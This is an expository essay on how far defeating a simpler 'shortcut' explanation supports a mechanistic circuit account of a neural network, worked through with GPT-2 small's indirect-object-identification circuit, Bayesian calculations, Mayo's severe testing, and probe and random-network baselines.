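# Defeated Shortcuts as Evidence for Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

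## What mechanistic explanations claim and how shortcuts are tested against them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computations inside it. People design the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers a network runs on, so researchers have to find out after training how the network solves a task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and checking the hypotheses.

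Researchers who favour a detailed account of a network's inner workings often test it against a simpler account of the same behaviour, such as a crude rule of thumb. When the simpler account fails, they count the failure as support for the detailed one. It is less clear how much support this gives, because the two accounts are rarely the only possibilities.

### Transformers and circuits

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. The values the network computes for an input are its activations. They change from input to input, while the weights learned in training stay the same.

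Two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), write to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between token positions. At each position, a head assigns weights, which add up to one, to that position and the earlier ones. It then brings over a transformed copy of the information at the positions with high weights, which it is said to "attend to". MLPs transform the information at each position separately. At the end, the network turns the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

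A circuit is a subset of these components and the connections between them that together carry out some task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a circuit as a way of describing a mechanism, in which the components are the nodes of a graph and the connections show where information flows.

### The running example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most studied circuits. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model predicts "Mary". The right answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

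Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts (Mary, John, John, with Mary as the answer) and second in BABA prompts (John, Mary, John, with Mary as the answer). Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, was 3.56.

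Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and is supposed to find the names, drop the repeated one and output the one that remains. The name movers, near the output, attend from the last position to earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Without the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), they might copy either name. The S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", using information from earlier heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred. Negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's prediction. Backup name movers mostly contribute little until the main name movers are disabled, and then take over the copying. When the researchers disabled all three main name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

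### Removing parts of a network

Researchers test whether an attention head matters by overwriting its activation and observing how the output changes. This method is called ablation, and its variants differ in what replaces the original activation.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the activation's usual average value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. Their inputs were ABC prompts, which use the same sentence templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The average keeps whatever is constant across these prompts, such as the fact that a name belongs in a given position, but removes information about which name it was. Resampling ablation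 uses the activation from one other input, such as "When Paul and Anna went for a walk, Lucy gave an apple to". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that the two methods are quite different even over the same inputs, because mean ablation inserts an average activation while resampling ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions.

The choice of replacement also determines which information the test can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden. The test will detect a component whose activation distinguishes the two, but not one that only represents "political leader", because its activation is about the same for both.

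### Three claims of increasing strength

A published circuit usually combines several claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance, its causal role, and the way roles depend on one another. For IOI, researchers would have to establish that a given head matters, that it plays a certain role, and that the network as a whole runs the find-drop-output algorithm.

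Relevance is the easiest claim to show. When Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value on an ABC prompt, the logit difference dropped sharply for three late heads. That result alone does not establish that the three heads copy names, because a head that boosted all words of a certain kind, or one that suppressed a competitor, might produce a similar drop. A small drop also does not prove that a head has no role, as the backup name movers show.

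Wang and colleagues used a different kind of evidence for the copying role. They calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a single name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they swapped in outputs from prompts with either the positions of the names or the names themselves changed. The resulting logit differences fitted the sum of 2.31 times a position signal and 0.99 times a name signal, where each signal is +1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. So these heads pass on both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect.

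Testing the claim about the whole algorithm requires a prediction that depends on the parts working together. If the model finds the answer by spotting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a middle sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the middle sentence mentioned the subject instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that duplicate detection matters, but weaker evidence for the particular circuit, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra mention of the indirect object, a behavior the original analysis does not cover.

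The network may also use more than one algorithm. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over all prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits differed strongly with the order of the names, and the heads received different signals in different groups of prompts. Franco and colleagues interpreted these differences as distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. "Drop the repeated name" may therefore describe the answers for both name orders while the network computes them in different ways.

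### Scoring a circuit

Researchers judge a circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour is left. They call the result faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a normalised version:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) ÷ (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

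The score can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. The empty circuit is the network with every component under study ablated, and its score serves as the baseline. A value of 0 means that the circuit scores no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

In an invented example, a circuit scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the full model 3.5. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.0 − 0.2) ÷ (3.5 − 0.2), or about 0.85. If the empty circuit had scored 2.0, faithfulness would fall to 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, because most of the circuit's score would have been reached without it. Wang and colleagues report 87% for their circuit, which is its logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's score from either.

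*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied the normalised formula to the same 26 heads and got 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling ablation. Only the replacement values differed between the two tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, so a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

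An average can also hide differences between prompts. Under mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit chose the same name as the full model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Such a circuit is a better explanation of how to do the task than of how GPT-2 small behaves.

### A shortcut and its defeat

A shortcut is a simpler alternative to the favoured explanation of an effect. It may be a surface rule, an untrained network, or a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares published circuits with random ones. Many studies never test their explanation against a shortcut, and Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's ongoing problems.

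An obvious shortcut for IOI is to copy the first name. This rule gives the right answer on every ABBA prompt and the wrong one on every BABA prompt, so it scores 50% on a set split evenly between the two. A model that scores 99.3% on such a set must get at least 98.6% of the prompts right in each order, so it cannot be following this rule throughout. A shortcut is defeated when it fails to reproduce the effect in a given test, as this one does. The residual is the part of the effect that the shortcut leaves unexplained, here 49.3 percentage points.

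The rule fails only because the test set includes BABA prompts. On ABBA prompts alone it would have scored 100%, and accuracy could not have distinguished it from the circuit. Even the balanced set does not rule out a network that copies the first name in ABBA prompts and gets BABA prompts right some other way. The findings of Franco and colleagues make such an order-dependent mechanism plausible.

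The test does not rule out other simple rules, such as "boost the name seen once" or "suppress the repeated name". The second is close to what the published circuit is supposed to do.

| Names in the prompt | Copy the first name | Suppress the repeated name | Boost the name seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Mary (right) | Mary (right) | Mary (right) |
| John, Mary, John | John (wrong) | Mary (right) | Mary (right) |
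| John, Mary, Mary, John | John (wrong) | no preference | no preference |

No number of ordinary IOI prompts will separate the two surviving rules, because they agree on all of them. The prompts that repeat both names do not help either, since both rules then fall silent. (GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time on those prompts, so something beyond either rule must be contributing.)

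Looking inside the network helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that disrupting the S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". But attention weights add up to one, so removing a signal that suppresses John can look the same as removing one that boosts Mary. The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", which favours suppression, but the altered prompts in the signal experiments changed the information about both names together. A more telling experiment would change only the name that occurs once and leave the repeated name where it was. The heads' output should then work as well as before if it signals "avoid John", but not if it signals "choose Mary".

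A shortcut can also be a smaller set of the model's components. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The smaller circuit was at least as faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. The researchers also disabled the same heads in each circuit and in the full model and compared the results. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at a time, because the full model held up much better than it did. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model. When they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, both circuits failed about equally badly. For the 26-head circuit, the discrepancy reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

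The catch-all contains every explanation except the favoured one and the shortcuts that researchers have tested. For IOI it includes "boost the name seen once", mechanisms that depend on the order of the names, and accounts that give the MLPs a larger part. (Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact and did not work out their role, though the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were disabled.) It also includes explanations that nobody has thought of, which no experiment can target directly. Stricter tests exist, such as causal scrubbing, which resamples activations in every way that should make no difference if a hypothesis is true. But the defeat of "copy the first name" leaves the catch-all almost unchanged. Whether that defeat should raise confidence in the 26-head circuit, and by how much, depends on how probable the same result would be under the untested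 explanations.

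## How far one failed alternative should raise belief in another

When researchers defeat a shortcut and count the result as support for their own account, the argument is roughly this:

1. Either the shortcut (S) or the favoured explanation (H) produces the effect.
2. S fails to reproduce the effect, so S is false.
3. Therefore H produces the effect.

The problem with this argument is in its premises. The conclusion follows from them, and arguing by elimination is legitimate in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors as central to Bayesian reasoning, which expresses degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in.

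### Three gaps in the argument

The first premise lists two explanations, but there are nearly always more. For IOI, "boost the name seen once" is a third possibility besides "copy the first name" and the 26-head circuit. If the list is incomplete, the argument doesn't prove its conclusion, though it may still provide some evidence for it.

The second premise is that if S failed the test, S is false. But sometimes S fails because the test is flawed. For instance, an ablation can disturb the network so much that even a correct explanation of it seems to fail.

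The word "or" is also a problem because a network may run S and H together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term overdetermination for cases where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and argues that this is common in neural networks. In such a network, S could reproduce the whole effect while H was also running. S could also produce only part of the effect. If a network copied the first name only in ABBA prompts, "copy the first name" would fail the test and yet account for half of the network's right answers. Defeating S therefore shows only that S does not explain all of the behaviour, and S may still explain part of it.

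The argument can be put in numbers only if the hypotheses don't overlap. Let S mean that the shortcut alone produces the effect, H that the favoured mechanism alone does, and C (the catch-all) that anything else does, including a combination of the shortcut and the mechanism. Exactly one of the three is true, so their probabilities add up to one. A researcher who would accept the mechanism with a small contribution from the shortcut can count such combinations under H, but should decide this before running the test.

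### The calculation

Write F for the result that S fails the test. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H after that result:

P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) ÷ P(F)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the test, and P(F | H) is the probability that S would fail if H were true. P(F), the overall probability of failure, is the sum over the three hypotheses of each one's prior times the probability of failure under it.

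Start with a perfectly reliable test. If S is true, it never fails, and if H or C is true, it always does. P(F) is then P(H) + P(C), which is the same as 1 − P(S), and the formula shrinks to

P(H | F) = P(H) ÷ (1 − P(S))

The catch-all follows the same rule, with P(C) in the numerator. Since the probabilities of H and C grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. The probability S loses is split between H and C in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

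The table shows this calculation for three invented sets of priors. The last column is for a less reliable test, which a true shortcut fails 20% of the time.

| Priors | After a reliable defeat | After a defeat with 20% false defeats |
|---|---|---|
| S 0.5, H 0.2, C 0.3 | S 0, H 0.40, C 0.60 | S 0.17, H 0.33, C 0.50 |
| S 0.1, H 0.2, C 0.7 | S 0, H 0.22, C 0.78 | S 0.02, H 0.22, C 0.76 |
| S 0.9, H 0.05, C 0.05 | S 0, H 0.50, C 0.50 | S 0.64, H 0.18, C 0.18 |

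In the top row, the probability of H doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but H is still more likely to be false than true because the catch-all was more probable at the start and remains so. After a reliable defeat, H ends up above one half only if it started out more probable than the catch-all.

In the middle row, the probability of H barely changes because hardly anyone believed the shortcut, so defeating it freed up very little probability. Defeating many such straw men does not help much either, because the effect depends on their combined prior. Ten defeated shortcuts with a prior of 1% each raise the probability of H as much as a single one with a prior of 10%.

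In the bottom row, the probability of H rises tenfold because the shortcut was the obvious explanation and it failed. The probability of the catch-all also rises tenfold.

Saying that the defeat "supports" H doesn't distinguish between these cases. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, points out that philosophers of science mostly say evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability at all, while theoretical physicists often use "confirmed" to mean established beyond reasonable doubt. The defeat confirms H in the philosophers' sense in every row, but never in the physicists' sense.

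### When the test may be wrong

Let f be the probability that a true shortcut fails the test anyway. The formula becomes

P(H | F) = P(H) ÷ (1 − P(S) × (1 − f))

This reduces to the reliable case when f is 0. When f is 1, S fails whether or not it is true, so its failure doesn't change the probability of H.

In the top row of the table, a false-defeat rate of 20% lowers the probability of H after the defeat from 0.40 to 0.33 and leaves the shortcut at 0.17. The effect is much larger in the bottom row, where the shortcut is still the most probable explanation after its defeat, at 0.64. Someone who is 90% sure of S, and who knows that the test wrongly rejects one true shortcut in five, should conclude from a defeat that the test was probably wrong. A test therefore needs to be most reliable when the shortcut is most probable beforehand, which is also when a defeat would be most impressive.

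Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. A true shortcut would then fail two such tests with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so if S fails both, H in the top row rises to 0.38. Further tests bring H closer to 0.40 but never past it, because they can only remove the probability still assigned to S. If both tests share a flaw, such as the same unsuitable replacement values in an ablation, the second may add nothing.

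### Why success and failure are not mirror images

The shortcut's success need not count against H as much as its failure counts in favor of H. Failure supports "not S", and every rival of S shares in that support. If S succeeds, we lose one reason for believing H, namely that nothing simpler would suffice. Success refutes H only if S could not have succeeded with H true.

A failed shortcut could often have succeeded even if the mechanistic explanation were true. For example, "copy the first name" would give the right answer on a test set containing only ABBA prompts. That success would not be evidence against the 26-head circuit, and it would not weaken the direct evidence that the name movers copy names.

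A rule of probability theory ties the two outcomes together. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, states it as follows: the average of the possible posterior probabilities, weighted by how probable each outcome is, must equal the prior. For the shortcut test,

P(H) = P(H | F) × P(F) + P(H | not F) × P(not F)

The rise in the probability of H after a failure, multiplied by the probability of failure, equals the fall after a success, multiplied by the probability of success. A result that everyone expects can therefore shift the probability of H only a little, and any shift from the opposite result is much larger.

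With the perfectly reliable test, a shortcut's success takes H to zero, and the rise in H from failure divided by the fall from success is P(S) ÷ (1 − P(S)). In the top row of the table, H would rise or fall by 0.2. In the middle row, it would rise by 0.02 or fall by 0.2, and in the bottom row, it would rise by 0.45 or fall by 0.05. Whether success or failure changes H more therefore depends on how probable the shortcut was before the test.

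In a more realistic test, S could match the effect even if it is false. Suppose the chance of this is one half under both H and C, with the priors from the top row. If S fails, the probability of H still rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If S matches the effect, which now has a probability of 0.75, the probability of H falls to 0.13. The rise is larger than the fall but less likely, and the expected probability of H remains 0.2.

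Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which a wicked life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were said to feign virtue. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by treating a large drop in performance after ablating a head as evidence that the head does some job, and a small drop as evidence that it does the job but backup heads took over. Either reading may be right in a given case, but the two outcomes cannot both raise the probability that the head does the job. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the backup heads directly.

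### What does favour the explanation over the catch-all

To move H relative to C, a researcher needs an outcome that is more probable under H than under C. Suppose S has been reliably defeated, leaving H at 0.4 and C at 0.6, and some new outcome has a probability of 0.9 under H and 0.3 under C. If it occurs, H rises to

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.67

This one result makes H more probable than the catch-all, which the defeat of S could not do. But if the outcome does not occur, H loses most of its probability, falling to about 0.09.

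A specific prediction is more likely to fail, but it supports an explanation more if it succeeds. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One weather theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another names the three days. A 30-day month has 4,060 possible sets of three days, so the second theory would be far more impressive if it turned out right. A mechanistic explanation that predicts only that performance will drop is like the first theory, while one that predicts which wrong answer the network will switch to, and by how much, is more like the second.

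Even a specific prediction may not be unique to H. The 0.3 in the example is an average over all the explanations in the catch-all. Perhaps a third of the catch-all, by probability, predicts the outcome as strongly as H does (0.9), while the rest rules it out, which gives the same average of 0.3. After the outcome occurs, only the explanations that made the same prediction as H remain in the catch-all, so more experiments of the same kind would leave H at 0.67.

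GPT-2 small makes more mistakes on IOI prompts when both names are repeated. These mistakes favor the IOI circuit over explanations that ignore repetition, but not over "boost the name seen once", which also predicts them.

A shortcut's defeat can also weaken the catch-all. Any mechanism that would give the same wrong answers on BABA prompts as "copy the first name" fails with it, even one nobody has described. If such mechanisms made up half of the catch-all in the table's top row, a reliable defeat would raise H to 0.57 instead of 0.40. For IOI the real share must be tiny, because any serious account of GPT-2 small has to get BABA prompts right. When a shortcut fails for a less obvious reason, its defeat might rule out more of the catch-all.

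### Comparing hypotheses without priors

All these results depend on priors, and nobody knows what the prior of a 26-head circuit should be. One response is to leave priors out and ask only which of two hypotheses the evidence favours. According to the law of likelihood, evidence favours the hypothesis under which it is more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities, which are called the hypotheses' likelihoods, measures how strongly. The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober wrote well-known accounts of this approach.

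Suppose a shortcut fails its test 20% of the time when it is true and always when it is false. Under the law, S's failure then favours H over S by 5 to 1. If S is as likely to fail under C as under H, its failure does not favour H over C.

Likelihoods alone do not determine what to believe. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* gives the example of a tuberculosis test that detects the disease in 99% of people who have it and gives a false positive in 1% of people who don't. A positive result for a randomly chosen person favours "has tuberculosis" over "does not" by 99 to 1. But if only one person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that this person has it is still about 1%. Similarly, evidence can strongly favour an explanation over a shortcut while the explanation remains improbable.

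The law is also difficult to apply to the catch-all, because it needs a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" does not supply one. The 0.3 used above assumes that a third of the catch-all predicted the outcome. If two thirds had predicted it, the average would be 0.6 and H would have risen only to 0.5. There is no probability to put into the average for explanations that nobody has thought of.

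Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, parts of which appear in *G.A. Barnard* (2017), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog. George Barnard objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data under "something else" would be vague, but thought the method would work as long as one could honestly call "something else" improbable. Barnard was not satisfied, and asked what the probability is that a penny lands heads, given "something else".

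Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, suggested treating the probabilities as conditional on the hypotheses proposed so far, and adding new hypotheses to the list as people think of them. That is consistent, but without the catch-all in the top row of the table, the probability of H starts at 0.29 and rises to 1 once S is reliably defeated. It would rise to 1 however poor an explanation H was, provided that nobody had proposed a third. Egon Pearson warned at the time that people begin by knowing that the probabilities are conditional, "and when you come to the answer you forget about it".

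Barnard also worried that when two experiments each give a hypothesis a probability of one third, the figures do not mean the same thing if the researchers considered different alternatives. Similarly, a probability of 0.9 for a circuit would mean something different if the circuit was compared with one random baseline rather than a dozen serious rivals.

Another participant, Bartlett, objected that a new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a higher one the next. A decent answer is to split the new hypothesis off from the old catch-all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes. Doctors do this when they discover a disease that could explain symptoms they had put down to an unknown cause. If C has a probability of 0.6 and someone proposes "boost the name seen once", that idea might receive 0.2, leaving C with 0.4. The probability of H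 stays the same, because naming a rival is not evidence against H.

Savage's condition is harder to meet. In the top row, "something else" is the most probable hypothesis after the shortcut fails. Whether it is that probable in a real case is an empirical question, but researchers cannot assume that its probability is small.

### Severe testing

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) rejects the idea that evidence is about how probable hypotheses are. In her account, data support a hypothesis only if it passes a severe test. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and the test must have had a high probability of showing worse agreement if the hypothesis were false. Such probabilities describe how often a testing procedure goes wrong, not degrees of belief.

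Mayo calls the three-line argument's mistake the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. The fallacy is to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis because a rival does much worse, when the two do not cover all the possibilities. Her example, taken from Van Dongen and colleagues, is the sighting of one white swan. The sighting refutes "all swans are black" and is quite probable if 90% of swans are white, so the comparison overwhelmingly favors the 90% hypothesis. Yet the sighting does almost nothing to rule out 30%, 60%, or any other figure.

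By this standard, the defeat of a shortcut S can be a severe test of "not S". If S would fail only 2% of the time when true, its failure is good evidence that it is false. The same defeat is not a severe test of the mechanistic explanation H. If something in the catch-all C were true instead, S would still have failed, so the experiment could not have shown that H was wrong. Bayesians and Mayo therefore agree that the defeat does not separate H from C, but they disagree about what H has gained. A Bayesian may say that its probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while on Mayo's view nobody has severely tested it yet.

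Mayo's critics reply that severe testing also has a catch-all problem. It needs the probability that H would have done worse "if H were false", and H can be false in countless ways. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that there is no general recipe for that probability. Robert, a Bayesian, makes a similar complaint in *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book that Mayo co-edited. He adds that counting every conceivable rival is self-defeating, because some model always fits any dataset perfectly. He thinks researchers need a definite alternative anyway, since they must work with something if they reject the hypothesis.

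Mayo's answer is to test small claims. Within a statistical model, "the average is above 150" and "the average is 150 or below" cover all the possibilities, so the probability of error is well defined. The model's own assumptions need separate checks. She does not think that a single experiment can severely test a whole theory. Her historical example is the bending of starlight by the sun. Researchers first had to establish that the bending was larger than Newton's theory allowed, then show that the sun's gravity caused it. They ruled out, one by one, a number of attempts to save Newton's theory, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did.

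In the comments below the Barnard post, Mayo argues that severe testing also deals with some unknown rivals, because a severe test that rules out bending below a certain size rules out every theory that implies such bending, including those no one has invented. Michael Lew, a commenter, responds that this is no special advantage of severity, since a Bayesian can recalculate in the same way once a new theory appears. He seems to be right about the logic. Both methods eliminate rivals that conflict with a result, such as unnamed mechanisms that would fail on BABA prompts, and leave those that agree with it.

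By contrast, Van Dongen and colleagues argue that severity makes no sense without a specific competitor. Seeing one white swan tests "90% of swans are white" severely if the alternative is that all swans are black, but only weakly if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. They want to keep severity but define it in Bayesian terms. In the passage Mayo quotes, there is evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor (the ratio of the likelihoods) is high enough and misleading evidence for the claim would be improbable if its competitor were true. Mayo objects that the final clause should read "if the claim were false".

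That difference in wording determines whether H passes a shortcut test severely. With a false-defeat rate of 2%, the Bayes factor for H over S is 50, which counts as "very strong evidence" on the usual scale, and misleading evidence would be rare if S were true. H therefore appears to have passed severely on the Bayesian definition, but it has not on Mayo's. Van Dongen and colleagues could fairly answer that they want a claim compared with its most plausible and best-tested competitors, and that a random circuit or a crude copying rule is seldom one of these. But this only helps if researchers know which explanations are the best competitors, and one of those might be an explanation they haven't tested.

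Mayo also applies severity to the size of an effect. In her example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, the claim that it is above 151 with 0.84, and the claim that it is above 153 with 0.16. Similarly, good evidence that a shortcut falls short of the full effect may be poor evidence that it falls short by much.

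## What is left over when a baseline falls short

What the residual shows after a shortcut fails depends on the shortcut, so the residual can't simply be credited to the favoured mechanism. For IOI, "copy the first name" scores 50% and leaves a residual of 49.3 percentage points. Choosing between the two names at random would also score 50% and leave the same residual, but beating that baseline only shows that the model isn't guessing, while beating the copying rule shows that it doesn't always answer with the first name. Against "suppress the repeated name", which is right on every ordinary IOI prompt, the residual is slightly negative.

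A positive residual measures how far one baseline falls short. How much it supports the favoured explanation depends on what else could account for the shortfall.

### The method of residues

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill listed this kind of reasoning among his methods for finding causes and called it the "method of residues". If we subtract the part of a phenomenon that known causes produce, the remainder is the effect of the remaining causes. For example, we can find the weight of a lorry's cargo by weighing the loaded lorry and subtracting its empty weight.

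The lorry is an easy case because weights add and we know what is on board. Mercury's orbit was a harder one. Nineteenth-century astronomers subtracted the effect of the known planets' gravity from the orbit's slow rotation, and a small part of the rotation remained. Some attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. The subtraction was sound, but the list of possible causes was incomplete. Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity later accounted for the remainder.

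For a neural network, the sum looks like this:

total effect = s + h + c + i

Here s is the shortcut's contribution, h the favoured mechanism's, c the catch-all's, and i whatever arises only when these act together. The shortcut, the mechanism and the catch-all can all contribute at once, whereas the probability calculation treated them as rival hypotheses, exactly one of them true. Subtracting s leaves h + c + i. To read this as the size of h, a researcher must assume that nothing in the catch-all contributes (c = 0) and that the contributions add without interacting (i = 0).

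Mill acknowledged both assumptions in a later chapter, where he wrote that he had so far supposed, for simplicity, that each effect has a single cause and does not mix with other effects.

Neural networks often violate the second assumption too. In the IOI circuit, for example, plain subtraction would attribute only 5% of the logit difference to the three main name movers, because backup heads take over when researchers disable the name movers.

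An invented example shows the same problem with accuracies. Suppose a network scores 50% with neither the shortcut nor the mechanism working, 80% with either one alone, and 90% with both. The mechanism adds 30 points by itself but only 10 when the shortcut already works. Both figures are correct, and no single figure is the mechanism's "real" share.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers ran into this problem early with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy might mean that the network represents parts of speech, or that the activations only identify the word and the probe has learned which words are nouns from its own training.

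Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for the second possibility. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred, so "run" might be a determiner in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

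They trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three are practically tied on the real task, but the large MLP could have memorised almost everything. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP even did slightly better on the control (93.0) than on the real version (92.3).

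The choice of baseline can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better on accuracy only because words are easier to identify from it.

Selectivity is better understood as a warning about what the probe was able to do than as a breakdown of its accuracy. A selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that 26 points come from the network and 71.2 from memorising, because the two accuracies being compared come from different tasks. A probe that could memorise random tags did not necessarily memorise the real ones, which follow patterns and are easier to learn.

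*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later pointed out that a lookup table can solve the control task without learning anything. The table returns the tag that the word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Real language is more ambiguous (for example, "run" can be a noun or a verb), so the control is a rather artificial comparison.

Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports results for a control task on a trained network and a random one, and accuracy was substantially lower on the random one for all three probing methods tested. The trained activations helped with the supposedly meaningless task, probably by making words easier to tell apart. Subtracting control accuracy therefore removes part of the network's contribution as well as the probe's. Selectivity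 is nonetheless still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues present it as the baseline for probes in their 2026 review.

### Random networks as a baseline

A control task changes the labels but not the network. One can also keep the original labels and use an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for that number, so some came out statistically significant by chance.

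The interpretability version uses BERT, another 2018 language model, with all its weights set to random values. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, and a probe also predicted the sentiment with some success. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which they say would remove this particular artefact. They worry more about findings that are far above chance but no better than those from a random network.

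Their test for such cases has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the real network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights, and apply the same method to each of them.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the real network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, a network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the real network were itself random, it would get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. That guarantee covers only one test. Someone who tests 12 layers and applies the common correction of dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less, and therefore at least 239 random copies.

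The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies, though the later layers showed a rising trend. This can happen because a random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn that "terrible" tends to go with bad reviews.

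For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but a probe can get about as much of it from a network that has done no useful processing.

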